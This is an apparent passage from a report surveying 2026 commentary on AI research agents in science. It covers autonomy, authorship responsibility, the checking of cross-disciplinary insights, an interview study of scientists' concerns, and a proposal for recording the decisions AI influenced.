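In the newspaper commentary *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) questions whether science needs tools that design their own workflows and carry out research tasks independently. He warns that they may do more harm than slower, human-centred research. Co-Scientist fits part of his description because its Supervisor plans the run, but people still set the goal and do the experiments. His objection applies more strongly to the newer version that Google has connected to laboratory equipment.

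Most of the other proposals accept the tools and try to keep people responsible for the results. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that an AI system can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, so the scientists who use it must supervise it, disclose what it contributed, and answer questions about the work from colleagues and the public. A researcher who could justify testing a hypothesis only by its high Elo rating would struggle to answer those questions.

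Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) write in *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle* that people using AI to enter a new field may not know which questions to ask or which details to doubt. Scientists in Google's survey value insights from other disciplines, so they are least able to check the very insights they value. Asking a specialist to read the report is a simple precaution, and much cheaper than a failed experiment. The team also wants journals, funders and universities to agree on standards for transparency, so that the burden doesn't fall entirely on individual researchers.

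In November, the Allen Institute for AI published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists about what they want to verify and keep under human control. Its examples of their concerns include a literature review that overlooks conflicting evidence and a data analysis that nobody can reproduce. The sample is too small to represent all scientists, but both concerns match errors that the larger studies have measured or that users of Literature Insights could encounter.

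In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) makes the proposal that is easiest to adopt, which is to keep a short record during the work of the choices AI influenced so that others can check them. Journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which of their choices it influenced. For the barley group, the record might be a page with the research goal, the ideas the group rejected and why, and the evidence that persuaded them to test the sugar hypothesis first.
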